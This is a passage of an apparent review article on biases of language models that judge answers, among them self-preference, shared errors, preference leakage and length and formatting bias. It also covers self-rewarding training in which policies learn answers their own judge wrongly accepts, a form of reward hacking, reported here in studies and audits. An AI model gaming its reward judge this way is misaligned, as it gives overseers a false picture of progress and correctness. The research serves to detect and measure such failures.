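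To measure the effect on total scores, Pombal and colleagues subtracted the reference score from a judge's score for each author model, then subtracted the judge's average difference over all author models. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points and GPT-5 by 4.6. Six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so self-preference probably doesn't explain all of its 10.9. The reference may hide some bias because it includes a judge from every family. When the researchers removed the judge's own family from the vote, gpt-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. Judges were most lenient towards their own answers on criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health, although these estimates are uncertain.

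### Other formats and committees

The study also compared three formats on IFEval, using the nine models with open weights. All judges saw the same criteria, but they either marked the criteria, stated what fraction of them the answer met, or chose the better of two answers. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise choices than in the other two formats, which showed similar levels. The researchers suggest that a judge may identify its own answer more easily when a rival's is beside it.

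Marking criteria and choosing between two answers also lead to different kinds of error. When judges marking criteria overrated their own inferior answer, they tied it with the better one in 88% to 98% of cases and scored it higher in the rest. In training, such a tie gives the policy nothing to learn from, but a wrong pairwise choice produces a preference pair with its labels reversed.

A committee of judges can correct some of these errors. Pombal and colleagues replaced individual verdicts with the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's answers and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

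The committee's ratios also cast doubt on the measure. They were 4.18 for GPT-5's answers and 0.41 for Gemma 3 27B's, yet a committee with one member from each family has no obvious reason to favour GPT-5 over Gemma. GPT-5's failures are probably harder to spot. About 65% of them were in answers on which the twelve judges averaged less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

A majority vote can remove only the errors that a minority of judges make. On tests that every author's code had failed, the five judges still agreed with one another more often than chance, so they tended to pass the same wrong answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that judges of different types and from different vendors made correlated errors, and that combining them brought only small gains.

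Pombal and colleagues attribute the committee's benefit mainly to accurate members, but the regression they cite doesn't show this. It predicts the average of the members' ratios, not the committee's ratio, and more accurate members had higher ratios. All these results concern fixed answers, whereas a policy trained on a committee's verdicts could learn to write the kinds of wrong answers that most members accept.

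### Favour or a repeated mistake

The ratio may reflect mistakes that a model makes both as writer and as judge, rather than favour. Suppose a model treats Python's `range(1, 10)` as including 10, when it stops at 9. The model writes code with this bug, then makes the same mistake when it traces the code as a judge, and concludes that the test will pass. It would misjudge this bug in anyone's code, but its own code contains the bug more often.

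Pombal and colleagues tested a related explanation, that GPT-5's failures are harder to judge. When they grouped the answers by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was 0 in the easiest of the four groups and between 7 and 15 in the others. On the roughly 200 to 250 tests that GPT-5 and one other strong model had both failed, the ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet, 7.1 against gpt-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B, with wide uncertainty. Test difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the ratio. But two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, so these controls don't rule out that GPT-5 repeats its own mistake when judging. A stricter test would show GPT-5 another model's code with the same bug, much as Roytburg and colleagues substituted other models' identical wrong answers.

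Another result seems to support the idea that the judge recognises its own work. Among the nine open-weight judges, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for code the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it did not identify. However, code typical of a model probably also contains that model's typical mistakes.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from medical images. Six small models answered questions about the images, then judged all six models' wrong answers in a fresh conversation, without being told which model had written each one. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept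 about 70% to 90% of its own.

The researchers then asked each model to answer the question again without seeing its earlier answer. In 79% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer contained the same error or a compatible one. A model that repeats its mistake could accept the earlier answer without favouring its own text. Favouritism may still contribute, but repeated mistakes are common enough to explain a large part of the effect on this task.

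Shared errors can also look like favouritism even when marking does not depend on style or authorship. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, counting any matching answer as correct. This inflated the accuracy of weaker models and, in some cases, especially that of models from the same provider as the answer-key model.

The evidence on code is thinner. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that when models judged test cases they had written, most of their errors were accepting wrong ones. This is consistent with models repeating the mistakes they made when writing the test cases, but without a comparison to other models' test cases, it could also be general leniency.

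### Why training suffers either way

Rewarding wrong answers damages self-rewarding training, whatever the reason. If GPT-5 accepted all of its own correct code and 38% of its own incorrect code, the average difference in reward between the two would be 62% of the difference under a perfect judge. It would be 98% for code by unrelated models. A developer who measured the judge on other models' code would greatly overestimate how well it would train its own successor.

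GRPO's centring cancels a bonus added equally to every answer, but it would not remove the effect of a judge's favouritism on pass-or-fail marks. Favouritism can turn a wrong answer's fail into a pass, but it can't raise the mark of a correct answer that already passes. It therefore narrows the gap between right and wrong answers, although right answers still score higher on average.

A repeated mistake can be worse, because a judge that shares the policy's false belief may accept code with the resulting bug and reject code without it. The reward then favors the wrong code whenever that belief matters.

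Jin and colleagues observed such errors persisting in an experiment that did not change the models' weights. Each model received its own verdict and explanation as feedback and could revise its answer over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong after the last round but accepted as correct by the model, and only 1.5% to 5.9% had become correct.

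Hiding the author or changing the style might reduce a judge's favour for its own work, but correcting a repeated mistake requires new information, such as the result of running the code. Asking a narrower question can also help. Jin and colleagues had the model answer a specific question about the image that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, without showing it either answer. This lowered the false-positive rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best other method that worked independently of the proposed answer.

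### Relatives of the judge

Pombal and colleagues also tested whether the effect extends to models of the same family by calculating a family ratio, whose numerator is the judge's false-positive rate on its relatives, excluding itself. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's family ratio was 11.9, based on a single relative, gpt-oss-120B. When gpt-oss-120B judged GPT-5's code, its family ratio was 9.0, higher than the 6.0 for its own code. If favouritism were the main cause, gpt-oss-120B should be most lenient on itself. The result makes more sense if GPT-5's failures are hard to spot or if the two models make similar mistakes.

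The two Claude judges had family ratios of 1.6 and 1.7, almost the same as their self-preference ratios. The two larger Gemma models had family ratios close to 1. On HealthBench, the Llama judges were harsher on each other as well as on themselves, with ratios of 0.72 and 0.78.

A judge may be related even to a policy from another developer if the policy has learned from text the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges scoring students trained on data written by the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts and trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The judges then compared the students in pairs.

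The leakage score measures how much more often each judge prefers its own student than the two judges do on average. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this excess and the equivalent excess for Gemini and its student.

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the data. The two can be the same model, one can be derived from the other through training, or both can belong to the same family. The table shows the average scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini students.

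| Relation between data writer and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The preference was thus almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model. The drop for older related models may be partly due to noisier verdicts, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also weaker judges.

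The leakage score was almost zero in the comparison of GPT-4o's and Llama's students, at −0.1% with Mistral-7B as the student and 1.7% with Qwen-2.5-14B. The judges may still have been biased, because the score measures only differences between two judges, so any preference that GPT-4o and Llama share cancels out.

The judges could not reliably identify their own students' text, with accuracies between 30% and 53%, though a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. The students had evidently inherited recognisable features, and the judges responded to these features without being able to identify their source. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics.

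The training method also mattered. Training directly on the related model's answers gave the 23.6% above, while DPO on its pairwise verdicts gave 5.2%. Self-rewarding training often uses such verdicts, so the 5.2% figure may be more relevant, but it comes from one round of training with one pair of judges.

Models show a similar family effect when they judge image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models that read images score each other's captions. All twelve favoured their own captions relative to the other judges' scores, and some members of the LLaVA family also favoured one another's. The researchers suspect that reused components and overlapping training data are responsible.

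### Answers of equal quality

One way to exclude hard-to-spot mistakes is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 open-ended questions from twenty models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored them all. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answer with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders.

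The researchers measured each model's bias as the rate at which it chose its own answer both times, minus the rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the largest bias, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were near zero, and stronger models were not reliably fairer.

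The quality scores are rough. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than the margin within which two answers count as equal, although human experts agreed with 79.8% of the classifications in a set of deliberately difficult cases. The baseline corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for a judge's general preferences for length or style, which the researchers say it removes. When the designated answer is an arbitrary member of the pair, a judge that always prefers longer answers will choose it about half the time. If that judge also writes long answers, it will choose its own more often and appear to favour itself.

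Together with the rubric results, these figures suggest that a model's self-preference isn't fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers to open-ended questions, but it passed failing code 1.78 times as often when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. Qwen3-235B had a small bias of 0.090 towards itself on open-ended questions, but its ratio on code was below 1.

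To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had the judge pick the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, then took the majority of the five choices. Across the four strongly biased models, the bias fell by 31.5% on average, but LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 69.9% and the others' by much less. Asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased the bias slightly. Judging each criterion separately makes a familiar style less likely to decide the whole verdict, but a judge that shares the answer's mistake will still misjudge its accuracy.

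## Self-Rewarding Language Models and the growth of answer length

Experiments on finished answers can show that a judge is biased, but not how that bias affects a model trained on the judge's scores. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on its own scores, then repeated the process with the updated model as judge. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had doubled, and its answers were more than twice as long.

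### How the model trained on its own scores

Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 highly ranked answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations written by people, as examples of good writing. To make examples of good judging, they fine-tuned a model on these answers and had it score sets of human answers to the same question and explain its scores. They kept the judgments that agreed with the dataset's human rankings, which left 1,630 examples. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on both kinds of examples to produce the first model, M1.

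Each round of self-training then started with new prompts, which a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote in the style of the seed examples. A small test suggested that the trained models could have written them too. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The answers with the highest and lowest averages became a preference pair for DPO, unless the two averages were equal. Training on 3,964 such pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then wrote and scored its own answers, and training on the 6,942 pairs from that round produced M3. The judge in each round was a frozen copy of the policy from the start of that round.

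The judging prompt awards up to five points, one for each criterion an answer meets. The second point is for addressing a substantial part of the question, and the fourth is for answering it "directly and comprehensively". Only the fifth requires the answer to contain nothing superfluous, so even a judge that follows the prompt faithfully may somewhat favor longer answers.

Without the judging examples, the model often ignored the scoring format, and the scores it did give mostly converged on 4. Since equal scores give no preference pair, the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs, and the resulting models performed far worse than M2 and M3.

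### Gains and answer length in each round

The table shows the three models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4, and their average answer lengths on the same benchmark, presumably in characters. GSM8K (school mathematics) and Natural Questions (factual questions) have answer keys. The last column shows how often the model, as a judge, ranked two human-written answers in the same order as people had.

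| Model | Win rate | Answer length | GSM8K | Natural Questions | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.9% | 1,092 | 60.3% | 35.5% | 78.7% |
| M2 | 15.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% | 33.1% | 80.4% |
| M3 | 20.4% | 2,552 | 57.7% | 31.9% | 81.7% |

GPT-4 also compared the models directly on 256 other prompts. M2 won 55.5% of its comparisons with M1 and lost 11.7%, and M3 won 47.7% against M2 and lost 12.5%. The rest were ties. In the only human evaluation, Yuan and colleagues judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. Each successive model beat a baseline trained only on the 3,200 human answers by a wider margin than the one before.

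The benchmarks with answer keys showed no such progress. Between M1 and M3, accuracy fell by 1.7 to 5.8 points on seven of nine, stayed the same on one and rose by 0.8 points on the other. The researchers describe performance as roughly maintained and note that the training prompts were mostly unrelated to these tests. Several of the tests also measure which of the given options the model assigns the highest probability, which has little to do with writing a good answer. This last explanation doesn't apply to GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

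The improvement in judging is encouraging because the training data after M1 included no new judging examples. But the test used human-written answers, so it can't show whether M3 was better at judging its own, much longer answers.

### Why another judge cannot separate better from longer

GPT-4 had no part in the training, so M3 could not have learned to exploit GPT-4 in particular. But if GPT-4 also scores longer answers higher, a policy that learns to raise its own scores by writing more will also score higher with GPT-4. The win rate alone then can't show how much of the result is due to better answers and how much to longer ones. Self-Rewarding Language Models compares the answers in both orders, which removes the effect of position but not of length.

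Length would account for M3's whole gain over M1 if GPT-4, given two equally good answers that differ by 1,000 characters, chose the longer one about 64% of the time. This rough estimate uses a common model of paired comparisons in which each advantage adds to the log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses. M3's log-odds against GPT-4 Turbo are 0.85 higher than M1's, and its answers are 1,460 characters longer. A 64% preference would be strong but not implausible.

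The researchers used a second language model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, it compared the current answers with those from the previous checkpoint on 253 prompts. If Claude 2 favoured longer answers, this would have selected for them too. Human judges are a better check, though they may also favour length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They call length a possible factor in the results and say that using language models for both the reward and the final evaluation may need deeper analysis.

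The problem was already familiar from training on human preferences. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to give an answer a single score. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against these scores on three datasets, using PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO is based. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers into 20-token ranges of length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human preference labels, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when answers of similar length were compared. The share was 27% on synthetic conversations and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

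They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting policy to the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On the synthetic conversations, the figures were 64% and 63% respectively.

Another result shows that the simulated annotators do not simply count words. When the experimenters sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rate on WebGPT was 48%, even though these answers were longer than those of the length-trained policy (141 tokens against 118). Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding, so that writing more descriptive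 answers was the easiest way to reach the target length. Length and quality are thus hard to separate even when the reward depends on length alone.

Singhal and colleagues also found a preference for length in the data. In the WebGPT set, human labelers preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. The imbalance is small, but the reward models were most confident on the pairs where the longer answer was preferred. Balancing the data by length reduced the correlation between length and reward on all three datasets, though only slightly on the synthetic conversations, and accuracy fell on all three.

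### Judging the judgements, and a rule for near-ties

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, changed the method in two ways. The first was to train the model as a judge too. After writing and scoring its answers, the model acts as a meta-judge, comparing two of its own judgements of the same answer and deciding which is more accurate. The better and worse judgements form a DPO pair, as two answers do.

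The second change dealt with length. In the original method the highest-scoring answer always wins. In the new one, any answer whose score is at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

counts as one of the best, where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for that prompt and $\rho$ sets the width of the tier. The shortest answer in this top tier becomes the preferred one. The rejected answer is the longest in a bottom tier of the same width. If scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the top tier starts at 4.2 and the bottom tier ends at 3.8. A short answer with 4.2 points then beats a long one with 5, so the rule can override fairly large differences in score.

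Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and scored every answer eleven times. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, while its average answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters. A version with the length rule but no meta-judge reached 35.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on training the judge.

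To test the rule, the researchers repeated the fourth round of the version without a meta-judge, using different settings:

| Setting in the fourth round | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length rule ($\rho=0$) | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| $\rho=0.1$ | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| $\rho=0.3$ | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |
| Simple filter on answers over 2,500 characters | 32.9% | 33.3% | 1,982 |

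Between the first row and the third, answers became 257 characters shorter and the plain win rate fell by 4.2 points, while the length-controlled rate rose by 1.2. The same GPT-4 verdicts therefore favor the longer answers before the length correction and slightly favor the shorter ones after it. If length caused the whole fall in the plain win rate, an answer 1,000 characters longer would beat an otherwise equal one about 67% of the time, slightly more than the 64% that would explain the gains of Yuan and colleagues. The comparison is loose, since the models differ and the answers changed in other ways too, but it makes it plausible that length explains those gains.

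The test covers a single round, because all four settings started from a model that had already trained under the rule for three rounds, so it doesn't show how long the answers would have become without the rule. The comparison with Llama 2 is also imperfect, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers already averaged 1,899 characters and may have had less room to grow.

Training the judge made it score more generously. At first the meta-judge preferred the judgement that gave the higher score in 63% of comparisons where the scores differed, but after one round of training it did so in 98%. On a fixed set of answers from the starting model, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and in the last two they trained the model only to answer.

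Even the trained judge was weak, agreeing with GPT-4's choice on at most 59% of 170 answer pairs, compared with 56% for the untrained model and 50% for a coin toss. The model could still improve because DPO combines thousands of verdicts, so a small tendency to pick the better answer accumulates, just as a small bias does. However, GPT-4 was again the judge of this improvement, and the model barely improved on AlpacaEval's mathematics questions.

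### Length and formatting in newer judges

Not all of GPT-4's successors favour long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. He also tested pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. In the table, 0 means that the judge favoured neither version, and 1 means that it always chose the longer or the formatted one.

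| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |

The evidence that some judges favour longer answers is fairly good, but the evidence that Claude favours shorter ones is weak, because a score of −0.12 on 50 pairs could easily arise by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, so the Gemini judges may also have been responding to familiar text. All five judges could recognise useful length. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of the 25 pairs.

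Formatting had a stronger effect than length on most judges. Two human annotators preferred the markdown version in 57% of 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human sample is tiny, but the gap is wide. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but the remaining bias was still strong. In self-rewarding training, a model applies the biases of its own model family when it judges its answers. Both self-rewarding runs described above used Llama models, and the newer Llama in Soumik's test had the strongest preference for length.

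Some developers have tried to train the preference for length out of their reward models, and sometimes seem to have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K using wrong answers, concise correct answers (171 words on average) and wordy versions of the correct answers (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in both versions. An older DeBERTa-based model chose the correct answer at about chance when it was concise, and much more often when it was wordy. Several newer models did the opposite, choosing the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy. If the rewriting introduced mistakes, part of that penalty was deserved.

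The same reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. Between two wrong answers, all five models gave the higher score to the one stated without doubt, so training on their scores can reward a policy for sounding certain even when it is guessing.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates wordy from concise answers, or hedged from direct ones, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This worked for length, hedging and answer position. It did not work well for sycophancy (agreeing with the user) or for a preference for the style of particular language models, which apparently don't correspond to a single direction.

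### When correcting one bias feeds another

Removing one bias can strengthen the effect of the others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain why with a simple case in which a reward is a weighted sum of features of an answer. If the features follow a normal distribution among the starting model's answers, training shifts their averages by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma w.$$

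Here $w$ lists the reward's weight on each feature, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features among the starting model's answers, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to that model, as in DPO. Because of $\Sigma$, rewarding one feature also moves every feature correlated with it.

Suppose the reward gives equal weight to length, confident tone and true quality, each measured in standard deviations, and $\beta$ is 4. Confident answers tend to be shorter, because hedging takes words, so let the correlation between length and confidence be −0.4. Longer answers are slightly better, with a correlation of 0.2, and confidence is uncorrelated with quality. Training then raises average length by 0.20, confidence by 0.15 and quality by 0.30. If the developer removes length from the reward, length falls by 0.05, but confidence rises more, by 0.25, and quality rises less, by 0.25. The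 length bonus had limited the rise in confidence and added to the rise in quality.

A test on a fixed set of answers would miss this, because it would show only that the reward no longer depends on length. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting models for which every score on the fixed test set is identical, yet the same correction leads to better answers for two of them and worse answers for the other two. Telling these cases apart requires training a policy on the corrected reward, or at least selecting answers with it, and measuring what else has changed.

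They then ran the experiment with GRPO, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They used four random seeds for each penalty. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 points cut average answer length from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness, as the probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so the policy had probably not lost the knowledge. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so GRPO alone was not the cause.

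The loss of accuracy is much larger than the rise in confidence, and it is unclear how closely the two are related. Shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact, which could lower accuracy by itself. The reward model is one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, and several of the newer ones already penalised wordy answers, so the penalty may have corrected for a bias that was no longer there.

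Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested published corrections by using the corrected reward models to pick the best of several answers. One method cut the average correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But training and selection compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one, whichever direction the original took. Correction raised the length-controlled win rate in two cases and lowered it in two others, and it lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points in one case.

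They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better answers after training or selection, but measured too few other features to rule out that a different bias had grown. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in quality at that stage.

The length rule in *Meta-Rewarding* leaves the same question open. The paper's main results cover length, win rates and agreement with other judges, but not formatting or stated confidence. Since most of Soumik's judges strongly favoured markdown, a policy that can no longer gain by writing more could still gain by adding headings and bullet points, and GPT-4's win rates would not show whether it had done so.

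## A model trained on its own verdicts in school mathematics

School mathematics problems have known answers, so measuring a model's progress on them doesn't require another judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on their own verdicts on GSM8K problems and compared those verdicts with the answer key. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the main model's answers, though only 20% were correct. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found a similar gap without any training. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly revised essays in response to its own feedback, the scores it gave them rose well above those of human readers, who rated the last revision lower than the one before.

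### The training loop and the held-out check

In the main experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B served as both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then scored every answer between 0 and 1, without a reference solution. Answers that scored 0.5 or more counted as accepted. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and trained the model on these pairs with DPO for up to 96 steps a round.

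The policy had to answer without reasoning at length first, returning only a final answer and a short account of its working within 640 tokens. It solved 21% of the test questions this way. The same model solved 84% of GSM-Plus, a variant of the benchmark, when it could reason first. The restriction was deliberate, because a policy that is nearly always right gives the judge few wrong answers to accept.

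As a held-out check, a program compared the policy's final answers to 1,319 test questions with the official answers. Averaged over three runs with different random seeds, the share of answers the judge accepted (its pass rate) rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. Zhou audited runs of five rounds on 128 questions and found that the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy did not change measurably.

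On the 128 questions, the untrained model accepted 65% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterwards, so the answers had changed and the judge had not simply become more lenient. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were also shorter than before, with tidy working and faulty arithmetic, whereas answers in the runs of Yuan and colleagues kept getting longer.

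### How the gap arises

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, TPR (true-positive rate) the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and FPR its false-positive rate. The pass rate $p$ is then

$$p=a\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}.$$

Before training, the accuracy $a$ was 0.209, the TPR 0.964 and the FPR 0.651. Correct answers contributed 0.201 to the pass rate and wrong ones 0.515, for a total of 0.716, as reported. Zhou also gives the rates after training for the seed with the least inflation, a TPR of 0.965 and an FPR of 0.906. With an accuracy of 0.202, the formula gives a pass rate of about 0.92, a little below the three-seed average. The judge accepted correct answers as often as before, so the whole increase in the pass rate came from wrong answers.

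Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the judge-truth gap:

$$p-a=(1-a)\,\text{FPR}-a\,(1-\text{TPR}).$$

The gap was 0.507 before training and 0.735 afterwards. About two thirds of the final gap therefore reflects a weakness the judge already had, and training added the rest.

The formula also shows that the gap can hide errors, because rejected correct answers offset accepted wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct and the judge accepts 70% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the gap is zero even though 30% of the verdicts are wrong. TPR minus FPR avoids this problem by measuring the fraction of a perfect judge's signal that remains. In Zhou's run it fell from 0.313 to 0.059, so by the end the verdicts were almost unrelated to correctness.

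FPR cannot exceed 1 and the second term cannot be negative, so the gap can never be larger than $1-a$. A policy that is right 95% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.05, while one that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of 0.80. Zhou calls this a falsifiable bound, but it follows from arithmetic, since no judge can accept more than all of the answers. What an experiment can reveal is how close the gap comes to the ceiling:

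| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, GSM-Plus | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

The exposed settings are those in which the policy is usually wrong. A model can be right most of the time even on a hard benchmark. On the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B answered 64% correctly when it could reason, and the gap before training was only 0.086. The gap can also be small when the judge is unreliable. In the GSM-Plus run, which used a single seed, the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the gap was small only because there were few wrong answers.

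Zhou also proposes a warning score for use before training, $(1-a)\times\text{FPR}$, which is the first term of the starting gap, and reports that it ranks settings by how severe the inflation will be. The comparison of four sizes of Qwen3, on 128 questions with three seeds each, doesn't support this:

| Parameters | Accuracy before training | FPR before training | Warning score | Gap after training |
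|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.180 | 0.673 | 0.55 | 0.635 |
| 4 billion | 0.305 | 0.652 | 0.45 | 0.609 |
| 8 billion | 0.320 | 0.441 | 0.30 | 0.620 |
| 14 billion | 0.422 | 0.608 | 0.35 | 0.531 |

The 8-billion-parameter model has the lowest warning score and the second-largest gap. Before training, it was the strictest judge of the four, accepting 44% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 93%. So, at least within this model family, a judge that starts out strict may not stay strict.

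The same audit works for any task with a program that can check the result. *SeekJudge* (2026) applied it to agents that operate desktop software. For 75 training steps, the judge that supplied the reward graded each attempt, and so did a rule-based check that did not affect training. With CUAJudge as the judge, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points but the rule-based rate rose by only 5.1, so the check did not confirm 25 points of the apparent progress. With the paper's own judge, the unconfirmed part was 4.2 points. A third judge, OS-Themis, was so strict that its pass rate stayed below the rule-based rate throughout, but it still rose by 2.9 points more. The change in the gap between the two rates is therefore more useful for detecting reward hacking than the size of the gap.

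### The answer key as the reward

Training with DPO might raise a judge's pass rate regardless of how the preference pairs are chosen, for example by making the answers more uniform. Zhou tested this by choosing the pairs with exact match instead of the judge's verdicts and keeping everything else the same. Training on verdicts raised the pass rate by 0.14 and left accuracy flat. Training on exact match raised accuracy by 0.03 and changed the gap between pass rate and accuracy by less than 0.01. The inflation therefore came from the verdicts and not from DPO.

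The control also weakens the paper's claim that self-judging does not make the model more correct. The policy learned very little even from a perfect reward, probably because it trained on so few questions and had no room to reason. A self-judge could hardly have raised accuracy under those conditions, so the flat accuracy doesn't show whether a self-judge would help when the policy is able to learn.

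### Other judges accept the same wrong answers

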